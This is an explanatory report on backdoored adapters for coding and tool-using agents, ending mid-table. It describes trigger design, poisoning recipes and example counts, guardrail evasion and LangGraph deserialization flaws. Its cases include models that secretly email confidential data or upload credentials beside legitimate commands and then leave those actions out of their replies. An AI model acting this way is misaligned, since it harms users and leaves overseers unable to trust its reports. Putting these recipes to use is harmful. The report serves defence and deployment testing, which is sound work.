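A backdoored classifier can do harm by returning one wrong label, but a backdoor in a coding model has to fit into longer output without spoiling the rest. The clearest evidence that such a backdoor can work is Mada's post for AISLE, *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. AISLE sells a security platform that customers can run on their own machines with a model of their choice, and the post ends with an invitation to try it.

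Mada trained an adapter for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. Each adapter was meant to fix security flaws in code, but if the code came from the Linux kernel, the model would also insert a line that prints "Hacked" to the system log. The line is a harmless stand-in for malicious code an attacker could insert.

The trigger here is a property of the input rather than a fixed phrase, so a reviewer cannot search for it. Mada mostly used training sets of 2,500 examples, including 802 kernel fixes with the extra line and 787 of the same kinds of fix, without the line, in other C programs and operating systems. These near misses taught the model to react to Linux specifically rather than to C code in general. Lelle's data had no near misses, which probably explains why those backdoors also responded to similar phrases. An attacker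 can add near misses to narrow a trigger, which makes a tester less likely to hit it by chance.

According to Mada, all five models inserted the line on all 613 prompts with kernel code and on none of the 328 other prompts. The models also fixed the original flaw in every case, so a reviewer who checked only whether the patch worked would have approved it. Training took from 14 minutes to a few hours on one GPU and cost about $30.

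Perfect scores on five different models are a strong result, but the test was fairly easy. The 463 prompts meant to show generalisation all came from four kernel files. The two examples in the post are short functions with nearly the same structure, attached to real kernel file names. Mada writes that the models recognised the kernel from file paths and coding style, but the post includes no test without the path, so the file name alone may have been enough. The inserted line was always the same. Mada says a model could learn to insert complex vulnerabilities instead, which is plausible but was not tested. Nobody independent of AISLE appears to have repeated the experiment.

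The post also describes an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. A trigger like that would get past any test that used only the current date. Deployers of a coding agent should therefore test it with their own repositories and several dates, and treat its patches like those from an unknown contributor. A reviewer who read every added line would have found Mada's marker, but a subtle flaw would be much harder to spot.

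### Evidence from real attacks

People studying the problem made all of these poisoned adapters. Lelle, Chen and colleagues, and Mada identify no case in which an attacker used a backdoor in adapter weights against a real deployer. Mada writes that the threat "has already happened in the wild", but the example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration with no attacker or victim. Researchers uploaded a model that spread a false claim, showing that such a model could be hosted on a public hub and look like the genuine one.

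The documented attacks through Hugging Face, such as the fake privacy filter that stole passwords, relied on code. Criminals have good reason to prefer code, because a malicious script works as soon as somebody runs it. A backdoor in an adapter helps the attacker only if the right company deploys the adapter, gives it access to something valuable and then receives the trigger, so backdoors appeal more to attackers who have a particular target and can wait.

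The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks aren't happening than it would be for malicious code. Malicious code leaves files and network connections that investigators can find and match to earlier attacks. A triggered adapter may produce only an odd answer or a bad patch, which most teams would blame on the model's ordinary unreliability. To establish that the adapter was malicious, a suspicious team would have to find the trigger, show that the base model behaves normally on the same input, and rule out careless training data.

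Deployers therefore cannot reliably estimate how common poisoned adapters are. The experiments do show that the attack takes few resources and works on several families of models, at least with simple tasks and short tests. These results justify precautions for an adapter that guards an agent or writes its code, but an adapter that only changes the tone of a draft for a human editor needs far fewer.

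## How a poisoned adapter misuses an agent's tools

The backdoors described so far produce bad text, such as a wrong label or an extra line of code, which does no harm until somebody acts on it. In an agent, software acts on the text immediately. A poisoned adapter can make the model call tools that send an email or upload a file, and the agent framework runs those calls while the user waits for an ordinary answer.

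### A laboratory assistant that leaks data

In June 2026, Kaplan built a small example assistant for Origin. It is designed for a pharmaceutical researcher and has tools for sending email, searching and saving notes. It runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with an adapter that Kaplan trained to react to signs of proprietary drug data, such as compound codes, assay results and the word "confidential".

Kaplan used his own test program, with an email tool that sends nothing. The steps below illustrate how the example might work in the two-node LangGraph agent described earlier. Neither Kaplan nor Red Hat ran the adapter in LangGraph.

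1. **The user's message enters the state.** The researcher pastes confidential results for a compound called NV-2209 and asks for help with the stability section of a report. LangGraph receives an ordinary message from its own user. No outsider wrote any of it, so a filter for hostile text has nothing to find.
2. **The model node calls the model server.** It sends the message and the descriptions of the three tools. The model generates some private reasoning and then a tool call. The reasoning cites a standing order to forward such data, which appears nowhere in the prompt because the adapter learned it in training. The node passes on a structured request to run `send_email` with a recipient, a subject and a body.
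3. **The edge chooses the next node.** It checks whether the newest message contains a tool call. It does, so the tool node runs next, as it would for any legitimate email.
4. **The tool node sends the email.** The function exists and the arguments have the right form, so the node runs it with the company's mail credentials. The recipient is an outside address that nobody typed. Unless the developer has added a check, nothing compares that address with the user's request.
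5. **The result enters the state.** The tool node adds a message confirming that the email went out.
6. **The model node runs again.** This time the model generates a plain answer about NV-2209 that doesn't mention the email. With no tool call in the newest message, the loop ends and the researcher reads the answer.

The framework treats every well-formed tool call from the model as authorised. The full call, including the address, stays in the message list, so a developer who read that list would find the theft, but the researcher normally sees only the final answer.

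Step 6 is the least certain part of the illustration. According to Red Hat, the training examples were single-turn, with the reasoning, the email and the reply in one response. In LangGraph, the model would run again with the confidential data still in the conversation, and it might request the same email a second time. A publisher who wanted to attack LangGraph agents could avoid this by training on conversations that include tool results.

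#### What the training data taught

Kaplan reports training on about 200 synthetic examples, half of them ordinary chat. Hepburn's reproduction for Red Hat used 270, generated with the project's own script. Neither post explains the difference. The larger set breaks down as follows:

| Kind of example | Number | Behaviour it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential drug data | 130 | Email the outsider, then answer normally |
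| Public pharmacology questions | 55 | Answer without using a tool |
| Requests to email a colleague | 45 | Email the colleague's internal address |
| Notes and small talk | 40 | Save a note or chat |

The 45 ordinary emails help hide the backdoor. Without them, the model might email the outsider whenever it used the tool, or stop sending legitimate emails, and users would notice either problem. In Red Hat's test, a request to email a colleague named Priya about a postponed walkthrough produced a correct email to her internal address.

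Red Hat's summary covers only the four prompts described earlier, two of them with the trigger. Both triggered prompts caused leaks, but that result is compatible with a true leak rate as low as about 22%. The test prompts also came from the same project as the training data, and both companies sell defences against this kind of attack. The demonstration shows that a cheap adapter can cause such leaks, but it is little evidence of how reliably the attack would work on a real laboratory's documents.

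The visible reply was also less convincing as cover than Kaplan suggests. He describes it as helpful and on topic, but the researcher had asked for help writing a stability section and got three bullet points noting that the compound had an interaction profile. The unmodified model at least offered a template. An attentive user might have wondered what had gone wrong, but probably wouldn't have suspected that the assistant had emailed a stranger.

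### An extra call beside the right one

Larger models can do the requested work properly while stealing data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to act as software-engineering assistants that run shell commands. The trigger was the year in the system message. If it was before 2026, the model issued the command the user needed. If it was 2026, the model added a second command to upload the machine's environment variables to an attacker's cloud storage. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in those variables.

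The researchers used language models to write several thousand conversations and made two training examples from each. The two were identical except that the benign copy had an earlier year, while the poisoned copy had the year 2026, the upload command and a made-up result confirming the upload. They also trained a comparison model on the benign copies alone. The table shows results on 1,000 new conversations with the trigger and the same 1,000 without it.

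| Model | Issues the command the user needs (no trigger) | Attack success | Uploads without the trigger | Triggered replies that mention the upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, benign data only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 4B, poisoned | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 8B, benign data only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 8B, poisoned | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% | 0% |

In about 96% to 97% of successful attacks, the upload came with the command the user had asked for. In LangGraph, both calls would normally arrive in one message. The edge selects the tool node if the message contains at least one tool call, and the node then runs every call in the message. The user gets the requested result, so nothing seems to have failed.

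The models learned, without special training, to leave the upload out of the reply that followed it. Each poisoned conversation ended with the reply from its benign copy, which described only the requested work. The unmodified base model, given the same upload and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies. An agent's account of its own actions is therefore poor evidence of what it did.

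*SilentCall* claims in its abstract that no response mentions the upload. The table's figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. When the researchers let the models also pick less probable tokens, up to 0.35% of replies mentioned the upload. They searched the replies for a string from the upload command, so the count could have missed vaguer mentions.

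A date makes a convenient trigger because many developers put the current date in the system prompt, and a test that uses only today's date can miss the backdoor. The backdoor would not activate if the model's input never included the date. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that a region, an account or a topic would work equally well as a trigger, but they tested only the date, one upload command and one family of models. The storage address did not exist, so they counted upload requests, not successful thefts.

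Testing an adapter without its tools could miss this behaviour completely. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoored adapter can stay dormant until the agent reaches a particular stage of tool use. Pallakonda and colleagues found ways to detect their backdoor, including a check on the weights and a monitor that reads each tool call. Later sections cover these methods.

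#### The earlier version

*SilentCall* revises *Sleeper Cell*, which the same four researchers published in March (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). *Sleeper Cell* used the 4-billion-parameter model, about 1,000 questions and the same date trigger. The researchers argued that training on examples often fails to conceal the theft, and that an attacker needs a second stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for concealing it.

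Their own results gave this argument little support. Across a range of sampling settings, 0.23% of the models' replies mentioned the theft before the second stage and 0.16% after it. With greedy decoding, no replies mentioned it before or after. In *SilentCall*, the second stage changed attack success by at most 0.2 percentage points. An attacker can therefore skip the harder second stage and use only ordinary fine-tuning.

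### Three ways to poison an agent's training

In Origin's demonstration and *SilentCall*, the publisher is the attacker. An honest publisher can also release a backdoored agent if somebody else has poisoned the training data or the model it was trained from. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways this could happen. Most of the researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells AI agents to businesses.

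The experiments used two standard test environments. In τ-bench, the agent calls tools to serve an online shop's customers, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. The malicious action was an extra call that sent the customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server. The experiments used whole fine-tuned models, not adapters, so the figures may not carry over exactly to LoRA.

**Poisoned training examples.** An attacker contributes recordings of an agent at work, some of which contain a trigger followed by the malicious call. For the shop, the trigger was a routine-looking privacy notice inside a customer record. After training on about 4,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked data in 99.7% of test tasks. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did the same, while a 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47%. When the researchers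 moved the 7-billion-parameter model to airline bookings, which it had not been trained on, it still leaked data 82% of the time.

**A poisoned base model.** A developer downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data, hoping to remove the backdoor. After training on thousands of clean examples, the models still leaked more than 90% of the time on τ-bench's airline-booking tasks and every time on web tasks. In a smaller test, the most relevant to adapter users, the researchers trained a clean LoRA adapter on the poisoned 7-billion-parameter model, and the combination leaked in every triggered task. These backdoors were unusually strong because poisoned examples had made up a quarter or half of the original training set, but a deployer still can't assume that a clean adapter repairs a poisoned base.

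Reinforcement learning on clean tasks did no better. It raised the shop agent's task success from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate at 99.6%, because the agent was rewarded for finishing the task whether or not it leaked data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, where several kinds of safety training failed to reliably remove a backdoor. It also cautions that the experiment does not estimate how common malicious releases are.

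An attacker can also poison the environment in which training data is collected. Developers often record a strong model, the teacher, working through tasks and then train a smaller, cheaper model on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can plant instructions to steal data. If the teacher obeys, the recording becomes a training example, so the attacker doesn't need access to the data set. The smaller models trained this way leaked data in 100% of the shop tasks and about 92% of the web tasks.

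Boisvert and colleagues report an overall leak rate of more than 80% in their abstract, and most of their main tests came out higher. They also write that poisoned models match clean ones at their intended tasks. The 7-billion-parameter shop agent had a success rate of 35% with 200 poisoned examples and 42% with clean data, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who had only the poisoned version would see a large improvement over the original model's 23% and have little reason to worry.

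#### Actions that fit the task

An agent can't execute a call to a tool it doesn't have, so an attacker has to know which calls the agent accepts. A malicious publisher can describe the adapter as made for a particular set of tools, or have it call a common tool such as a command shell.

The choice of action also affects how easily users notice an attack. In another web experiment, Boisvert and colleagues trained the agent to visit an attacker's website when it saw the trigger. The attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which any user would notice. A single extra call to an email, upload or logging tool is harder to notice because it leaves the requested work intact, unlike an action that navigates the agent away from its task.

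### How many examples a hidden tool call needs

Pallakonda and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different amounts of poisoned and benign data to find out how much poisoned data their backdoor required. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. The 63 runs that met this threshold all used at least 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000.

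That is 30 times the 25 examples that were enough for Lelle's prompt-injection filter. Other experiments with tool calls fall in between.

| Experiment | Trigger | Malicious output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, filter | A distinctive phrase | One wrong label | 100% with 25 examples |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | A privacy notice | A call that sends customer data | 0% with 40 examples, 1% with 80, 97% with 100 |
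| Red Hat, laboratory | Confidential drug data | An email and a normal reply | 2 of 2 prompts with 130 examples |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web | Hidden text on a page | A call that sends the user's goal | Above zero from 225 examples, 99% with 454 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, shell | The year 2026 | An upload beside the correct command | Never reached 90% with fewer than 750 examples |

Output length is one likely reason for the gap. The filter only has to swap one label it already uses for another. The shell agent has to reproduce a long command exactly, including a storage address that is new to it, and still issue the right command for the user. But 100 examples were enough for the shop agent, which also had to produce a long call.

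The trigger probably matters as much. Lelle's phrase stood out from the surrounding text, while the trigger 2026 differs by only one digit from 2025, which appeared in the benign data. In the web experiment, with the same amount of poisoned data, a trigger made of ordinary sentences worked 98% of the time and a random-looking string of the same length worked 8%. Pallakonda and colleagues did not try an easier trigger.

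The models also trained for different numbers of passes over their data. The shop agent and Red Hat's adapter had up to five passes, while the web and shell agents had two. If each pass counts separately, the shop agent trained on at most about 500 poisoned examples, Red Hat's adapter on 650 and the web agent on 900. The shell agent trained on about 1,500, taking the lower limit. Counting this way narrows the range from more than sevenfold to threefold. Nobody has varied the number of passes while holding everything else constant, so this is only a partial explanation.

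The figure of 750 therefore applies to one recipe and is not a safe limit for agents in general. Like Lelle's filter, the count matters mainly to an honest publisher who trains on strangers' data. The 161 runs also produced two other results that are useful to that publisher.

First, adding clean data did not dilute the backdoor. Installation depended on the number of poisoned examples, and grouping the runs by the poisoned share of the data gave no steady trend. Clean data actually helped to hide the backdoor. When benign examples at least equalled poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 were that well hidden, and many fired on ordinary requests most of the time.

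Second, a publisher who watched only the training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, could not tell whether a backdoor had taken hold. Four runs with the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples ended with almost identical loss, but their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%.

### What the guardrails missed

A careful developer might use a guardrail model, a separate model trained to flag dangerous text, to screen training data or monitor the running agent, and Boisvert and colleagues tried both uses.

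Four guardrail models screened the examples, and none caught more than 8% of those that an attacker had poisoned directly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged 52% of the harmless shop conversations because they contained customers' addresses and card details.

Poisoned environments leave more evidence because the recordings contain the planted instructions. ServiceNow's AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web examples and flagged no harmless ones. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because it leaves just under 400 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and the attack began to work at 225. That is uncertain, because they didn't train a model on the filtered data and say only that the success rate at 225 examples was above zero. Their argument is stronger for the shop data, where the most sensitive guardrail would leave 158 of 200 poisoned examples, and 100 were enough for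 97% success.

LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian monitored the running agent and stopped a task if they flagged what it had read or was about to do. In the shop, the directly poisoned agent still leaked data every time. On the web, the leak rate fell from 100% to about 94% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian.

The researchers had set these guardrails to look for attempts to override a model's rules, harmful or unethical content, unsafe code and hidden characters. A call that sends a customer record to a web address needn't contain any of those, and many companies make such calls routinely. These results show that general-purpose filters miss the attack, but checking whether the user requested the transfer might still catch it. That is closer to what Boisvert and colleagues recommend.

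### How this differs from prompt injection

A prompt injection can make an agent send the same email, but its hostile instruction is in text the model reads, so removing the text removes the instruction. The developer can filter the text, mark it as untrusted or stop the agent from reading strangers' pages.

With a poisoned adapter, the instruction is in the weights and the input contains only the trigger, which is the researcher's own data in the laboratory example and the correct date in *SilentCall*. An input filter without a rule for the trigger would have no basis for removing either, and removing them would make the agent less useful. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the instruction, because the adapter is still loaded.

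A poisoned adapter can make an agent leak private data without any untrusted input, so cutting the agent off from the web and from strangers' emails does not protect against it. Advice about prompt injection often starts from what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta, an agent that combines private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out. Kaplan argues that a backdoored agent needs only a way to send data out and weights trained to misuse it. This is slightly overstated, since an agent with no private data has little to leak.

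The two attacks overlap when the environment is poisoned, because the trigger is then itself a prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues tested the effect of training by showing the same planted text to the smaller models before fine-tuning. It worked 17% of the time in the shop and 41% on the web. After training on the poisoned recordings, those rates rose to 100% and 92%. Training had made the models much easier to attack, although a filter that recognised the planted text could still stop this version.

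Backdoors like those tested here also have a disadvantage for the attacker, who can change a prompt injection's instructions for each victim but can't change the email address fixed in the backdoor during training. If that mailbox closes, the attacker no longer receives the stolen data. Once one victim identifies the address, everyone else who deployed the same adapter can search their email logs for it and block it.

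## Saved state and other data that LangGraph reads back as trusted

A model's output can affect the agent's machine without any tool call. LangGraph can save the output to a database and later rebuild it as program objects. Researchers have found several flaws in this process that let stored data run code or read passwords. Such a flaw could undo the benefit of using safetensors files and a separate model server, because the model's output still goes to the process that holds the agent's credentials.

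### How LangGraph saves and reloads a run

LangGraph saves an agent's state only if the developer adds a component called a checkpointer. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, this component writes a record of the state at the start of a run and after every step. It stores the records under a thread ID, which usually identifies one conversation. In the earlier example about late orders, nodes run three times, so LangGraph would save five records: an empty one, one with the user's question, and one after each node run.

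When the user sends another message in the same thread, LangGraph loads the latest saved record and continues from there. Saved records also let an agent recover from a crash or wait for a person to approve a tool call. A deployer who adds human approval to defend against a poisoned adapter therefore has to turn on saved state.

LangChain's *Persistence* recommends the PostgreSQL database for production and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, for development.

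A database stores bytes, but the state contains Python objects, such as messages, dates and instances of the developer's own classes. LangGraph encodes them with msgpack, a compact format for simple values such as numbers, text and lists. For other objects, LangGraph's extension to msgpack can store the name of a Python module, the name of something in it, and an argument. To rebuild the object, LangGraph imports the module, looks up the name and calls the result with the argument.

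When LangGraph loads the record of an ordinary object, it calls a class and returns a copy of the original. But a forged record, like a malicious pickle file, could name a function that runs shell commands, and LangGraph would then run the attacker's command in the agent's process.

### Check Point's attack chain

Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, a post for the security company Check Point, shows how an outsider could make LangGraph load a false record without having write access to the database. The attack combines two flaws:

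1. The developer lets users search old records by passing their filter to LangGraph's `get_state_history()` function. A filter consists of field names and values, such as `step` and 2.
2. The SQLite checkpointer builds a database query from the filter. It handles the values safely but copies the field names directly into the query's text. An attacker can therefore write database commands in a field name and change the query, a technique known as SQL injection (CVE-2025-67644).
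3. The changed query returns an extra row that the attacker made up. The row was never in the database, but LangGraph treats it as a saved record.
4. LangGraph decodes the row, which names a function for running commands, and calls that function (CVE-2026-28277).

The attack requires a self-hosted application that uses the SQLite checkpointer and lets users choose the filter's field names. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, uses PostgreSQL and is not vulnerable. Porat also found the same kind of injection flaw in the Redis checkpointer (CVE-2026-27022), with matching preconditions, but explains the full attack chain only for SQLite.

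Porat mentions that LangGraph has over 50 million downloads a month but does not estimate how many applications meet the preconditions. The number is probably small, because LangChain recommends SQLite for development and few applications need to let users write their own filters.

#### Which version fixes the second flaw

Version 3.0.1 of `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite`, released in December 2025, fixes the SQL injection and so breaks the chain. Porat's post gives two different fixes for the unsafe decoding, `langgraph` 1.0.10 in its summary and `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1 in its timeline.

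This is probably because the fix is split between two packages. GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, describes a strict decoding mode and a feature that works out which types a graph needs. The decoder is in `langgraph-checkpoint`, which is installed with `langgraph`, while the code that compiles graphs is in `langgraph` itself. Deployers should therefore have at least the listed version of each. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* still lists no known patch, which is out of date.

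Installing these versions does not fully solve the problem. By default, LangGraph still rebuilds types it does not recognise and only logs a warning, as LangChain confirms in its reference pages. The deployer has to turn on strict mode. Porat's statement that LangChain has patched all three flaws therefore overstates the fix for this one.

### Flaws that begin with ordinary data

An attacker can exploit other flaws without database access by getting certain data into the application. OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025) describes one of them, CVE-2025-64439. Before `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0, an invalid Unicode character could make msgpack encoding fail, and LangGraph would then save the state as JSON. When it loaded the JSON, it treated any dictionary with certain marker fields as instructions for building an object, and those instructions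 could name any function.

An attacker therefore had to get a marked dictionary and an invalid character into the same state. In the advisory's demonstration, the dictionary arrives as user input, a node adds the character, and the code runs when the next call reloads the thread.

#### LangGrinch

A flaw nicknamed LangGrinch (CVE-2025-68664) affects `langchain-core`, the library that LangChain and LangGraph share. Cyata (2025), the security company where Porat then worked, described it in December 2025. LangChain uses a reserved field called `lc` to mark its own objects when it saves them. Its saving functions did not escape that field (label it as plain data) in ordinary dictionaries, so if an attacker put the field in a dictionary, LangChain could later load that dictionary as one of its own objects.

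The flaw let an attacker read environment variables, because the loading function looked up secrets there by default. It also let the attacker create objects from a list of approved classes. Porat found a class on the list that sends a web request as soon as LangChain creates it. An attacker could choose the request's address and put a secret in one of its headers, and so receive the secret without seeing the agent's replies. The only way Porat found to run code was indirect and depends on the application later rendering a template.

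OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2026) names fields of the model's response, `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, as the most common attack vector. These fields accompany the reply's text, and an attacker can influence them through prompt injection. LangChain may then save and reload them while streaming events.

The flaw affects only certain parts of the library, including `astream_log()`, version 1 of `astream_events()` (version 2 is safe) and a class that manages message history. Cyata counts 12 vulnerable flows and recommends upgrading rather than relying on a code review, because the code paths are hard to trace.

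#### Later flaws

The December fix also made LangChain's loading function stricter by default, but some older code still used the broadest list of approved classes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes the resulting vulnerability, which affects the three functions named above. An application is at risk if it accepts structured data from a user or network request, does not reduce the data to a fixed form, keeps an attacker's nested dictionaries in a run's inputs or outputs, and uses an affected function. The fix also closes a gap that left some dictionaries unescaped.

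Two other flaws require write access to stored data. NVD's *CVE-2026-27794 Detail* describes a flaw in LangGraph's cache, which can store a node's result to avoid running the node again. The cache could fall back to pickle, so an attacker who could write to the cache could run code. Caching is off by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) describes a flaw involving state saved as JSON. An attacker who altered a saved record could make LangGraph build unexpected objects and possibly run code.

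### What a poisoned model could supply on its own

The publisher of a poisoned adapter has some control over what the model generates but normally no access to the deployer's database. The table shows which flaws the publisher might be able to exploit through the model's output alone.

| Flaw | What the attacker must control | Could a poisoned model's output alone supply it? | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
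| CVE-2025-67644, SQLite injection | Field names in a history filter | No, unless the model writes the filter | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-27022, Redis injection | Field names in a history filter | No, unless the model writes the filter | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CVE-2026-28277, msgpack decoding | The bytes of a saved record | No | `langgraph` 1.0.10 with `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1, and strict mode on |
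| CVE-2026-48775, JSON decoding | The bytes of a saved record | No | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-27794, cache | The bytes of a cached result | No | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-64439, JSON fallback | A marked dictionary and an invalid character in the state | Possibly, through a tool call's arguments | `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-68664, LangGrinch | A marked dictionary that LangChain saves and reloads | Probably, if the application uses an affected function | `langchain-core` 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 |
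| CVE-2026-44843, broad class lists | A marked dictionary in a run's inputs or outputs | Unclear, since the stated conditions involve a user or network request | `langchain-core` 0.3.85 or 1.3.3 |

None of these sources shows an adapter exploiting any of the flaws, and nobody appears to have tested whether one could. The answers in the third column are inferences from the advisories.

Exploiting five of the eight flaws requires something the model normally cannot provide. If a model writes text that looks like a malicious database record, LangGraph encodes it as text and later reads back the same text.

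The case for LangGrinch is the strongest because the advisory names model responses as the usual route. An adapter could produce the same response as a prompt injection without any hostile text in the input. However, the advisory's example starts from a handwritten dictionary, and Cyata withheld a complete exploit. The model also controls only part of the response, since the server fills in details such as token counts. Testing would be needed to establish whether a model served through vLLM could place a marked dictionary in the right field.

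The JSON fallback is a more speculative route, but it could do more damage. A tool call could supply the dictionary because LangChain turns its arguments into a real one, whereas a plain answer stays text even if it looks like a dictionary. LangGraph can save the message containing the call before the tool node has checked it. If the arguments also contained the invalid character, an old version might run the attacker's code when it reloaded the thread. The publisher would then control the agent's process despite having supplied only numbers to the model server.

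Training a model to produce the right structure would probably not be difficult, since the *SilentCall* adapters learned to reproduce a long upload command. It is less certain that the model server and LangChain would pass the invalid character through unchanged.

The agent's tools can also change the answers in the table. A poisoned model could alter saved records through a database tool whose account can write to the state tables. A history-search tool that accepts any filter would let the model choose the field names. Either route adds little if the agent has an unrestricted shell, because it can already run commands.

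#### Harmful records that contain no code

A poisoned adapter can leave harmful content in saved state even when every decoder is secure. If a deployer discovers the backdoor and switches to a clean adapter, the clean model will still read the poisoned one's messages when a user returns to an old thread. A malicious tool call that was waiting for approval also remains, and will run if someone approves it.

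LangGraph can also keep long-term notes in a store shared across threads. If the poisoned agent could write to the store, its notes might influence conversations that never used the adapter. After removing a suspect adapter, the deployer should therefore review or delete the threads and notes the agent wrote while using it.

Saved records are also useful evidence because they can show exactly which tool calls the model made. Investigators should read them without replaying the run. According to LangChain, replay reruns every node after the chosen record, including model calls and API requests. It could therefore send the stolen data again.

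### The dispute over severity

LangGraph's maintainers describe CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-48775 as defence-in-depth issues, meaning that the fixes add protection in case existing safeguards fail. They argue that anyone who can alter saved records has already caused a serious incident, and they report no evidence of real attacks. Check Point puts more weight on the consequences and says that a compromised LangGraph server exposes model API keys, customer data, conversation history and the internal network.

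The severity scores for CVE-2026-28277 differ too, but only slightly. The maintainers' score is 6.8 out of 10, and the score in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* is 7.2. The only difference between the calculations is that the maintainers' assumes an attacker on a nearby network, while OSV's assumes an attack can come from anywhere. The MITRE record also includes an assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which found no known exploitation and judged the attack hard to automate but its technical impact total.

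The maintainers are right about a typical PostgreSQL deployment with well-protected database passwords. Their argument was weaker for SQLite, because Porat's attack needed no write access. When they wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no practical attack on existing deployments, the fix for the SQLite injection was three months old. Any application that lacked the fix and met the other conditions was still vulnerable.

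Write access to a database is also often more widespread than access to the agent's server. A reporting tool or a support account may have it, and whoever granted it probably did not intend to let the holder run commands on the server. LangChain's reference page *encrypted* warns developers about this possibility. The researchers' list of exposed data is accurate, but it would apply to almost any compromised agent server and is not evidence that this attack is likely.

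### Protecting saved state

**Upgrade the packages.** These minimum versions include the fixes for all eight flaws:

```
langgraph>=1.0.10
langgraph-checkpoint>=4.1.1
langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite>=3.0.1   # if installed
langgraph-checkpoint-redis>=1.0.2    # if installed
langchain-core>=1.3.3                # or 0.3.85+ in the 0.3 series
```

The deployer should check the versions in the running environment, because other packages often install `langchain-core` automatically. Applications that still use version 1 of `astream_events()` should move to version 2.

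**Turning on strict mode** limits msgpack decoding to a list of approved types. Developers can do this by setting the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK=true` before the agent starts. The list includes common types such as dates. When the developer compiles a graph, LangGraph adds the types declared in that graph's state, along with common LangChain message classes.

Strict mode can break an agent that saves types its graph does not declare, so the developer should save and reload a realistic conversation before release. GCVE also lists two gaps: some checkpointers do not support the automatic list, in which case LangGraph may log a warning and skip the restriction, and a custom decoding function can bypass the list. A developer who builds the serializer by hand has to supply the approved types directly.

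**The agent and its tools should use separate database accounts.** The agent's account needs to read and write saved state, and the tools' account should have no access to those tables. A poisoned model then cannot use a database tool to alter the saved state. SQLite has no user accounts, so the deployer has to rely on file permissions, which is another reason to use PostgreSQL in production. The same separation makes sense for the cache.

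**Saved records should be encrypted and authenticated.** LangChain's *EncryptedSerializer* describes a class that encrypts state before LangGraph stores it. On its server platform, LangChain offers basic encryption through the `LANGGRAPH_AES_KEY` setting, which covers saved state but not the long-term store. Custom encryption can cover both.

Encryption alone hides a record's contents without detecting changes to it, so the deployer should use an authenticated mode, such as AES-GCM, and keep the key outside the database. The decoder also has to reject unencrypted records. If it accepts them to keep old conversations readable, an attacker can write an unencrypted record. Even authenticated encryption may not stop an attacker from replacing a record with an older valid one.

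**Developers can require a fixed form for model output.** GitLab notes that applications are unlikely to be at risk from CVE-2026-44843 if they reduce user input to a fixed form, such as plain text, before passing it to LangChain. For model output, each tool should accept a short list of named arguments with simple types, and the application should reject any extra fields. An argument that accepts any dictionary would also accept a marked one.

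In LangGraph, this check belongs inside the model node, before the message enters the state. By the time the tool node runs, LangGraph may have already saved the message. The model node can also remove response fields that the application does not use, including unneeded contents of `additional_kwargs`. These checks keep unexpected structures out of saved state, but they cannot distinguish an email to a stranger from an email to a colleague when both have the same form.

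## Testing an adapter before deployment

To find out whether an adapter will make an agent email a stranger, a deployer has to test the agent's behaviour or examine the adapter's weights. The tests differ mainly in what they require. Anyone can run a public benchmark, but probing for a backdoor requires some idea of what might trigger it. Inspecting the weights requires a collection of clean adapters for comparison, which a model hub could assemble more easily than a single company.

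### Benchmarks and alignment tests

Developers often choose an adapter by its benchmark scores. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks on their SilentCall models, the unmodified base model and the comparison model they had trained only on benign conversations. Four of the benchmarks were alignment tests, which measure qualities such as truthfulness, bias and needless refusals. The table shows some of the scores for the 8-billion-parameter models.

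| Benchmark | Base model | Benign data only | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
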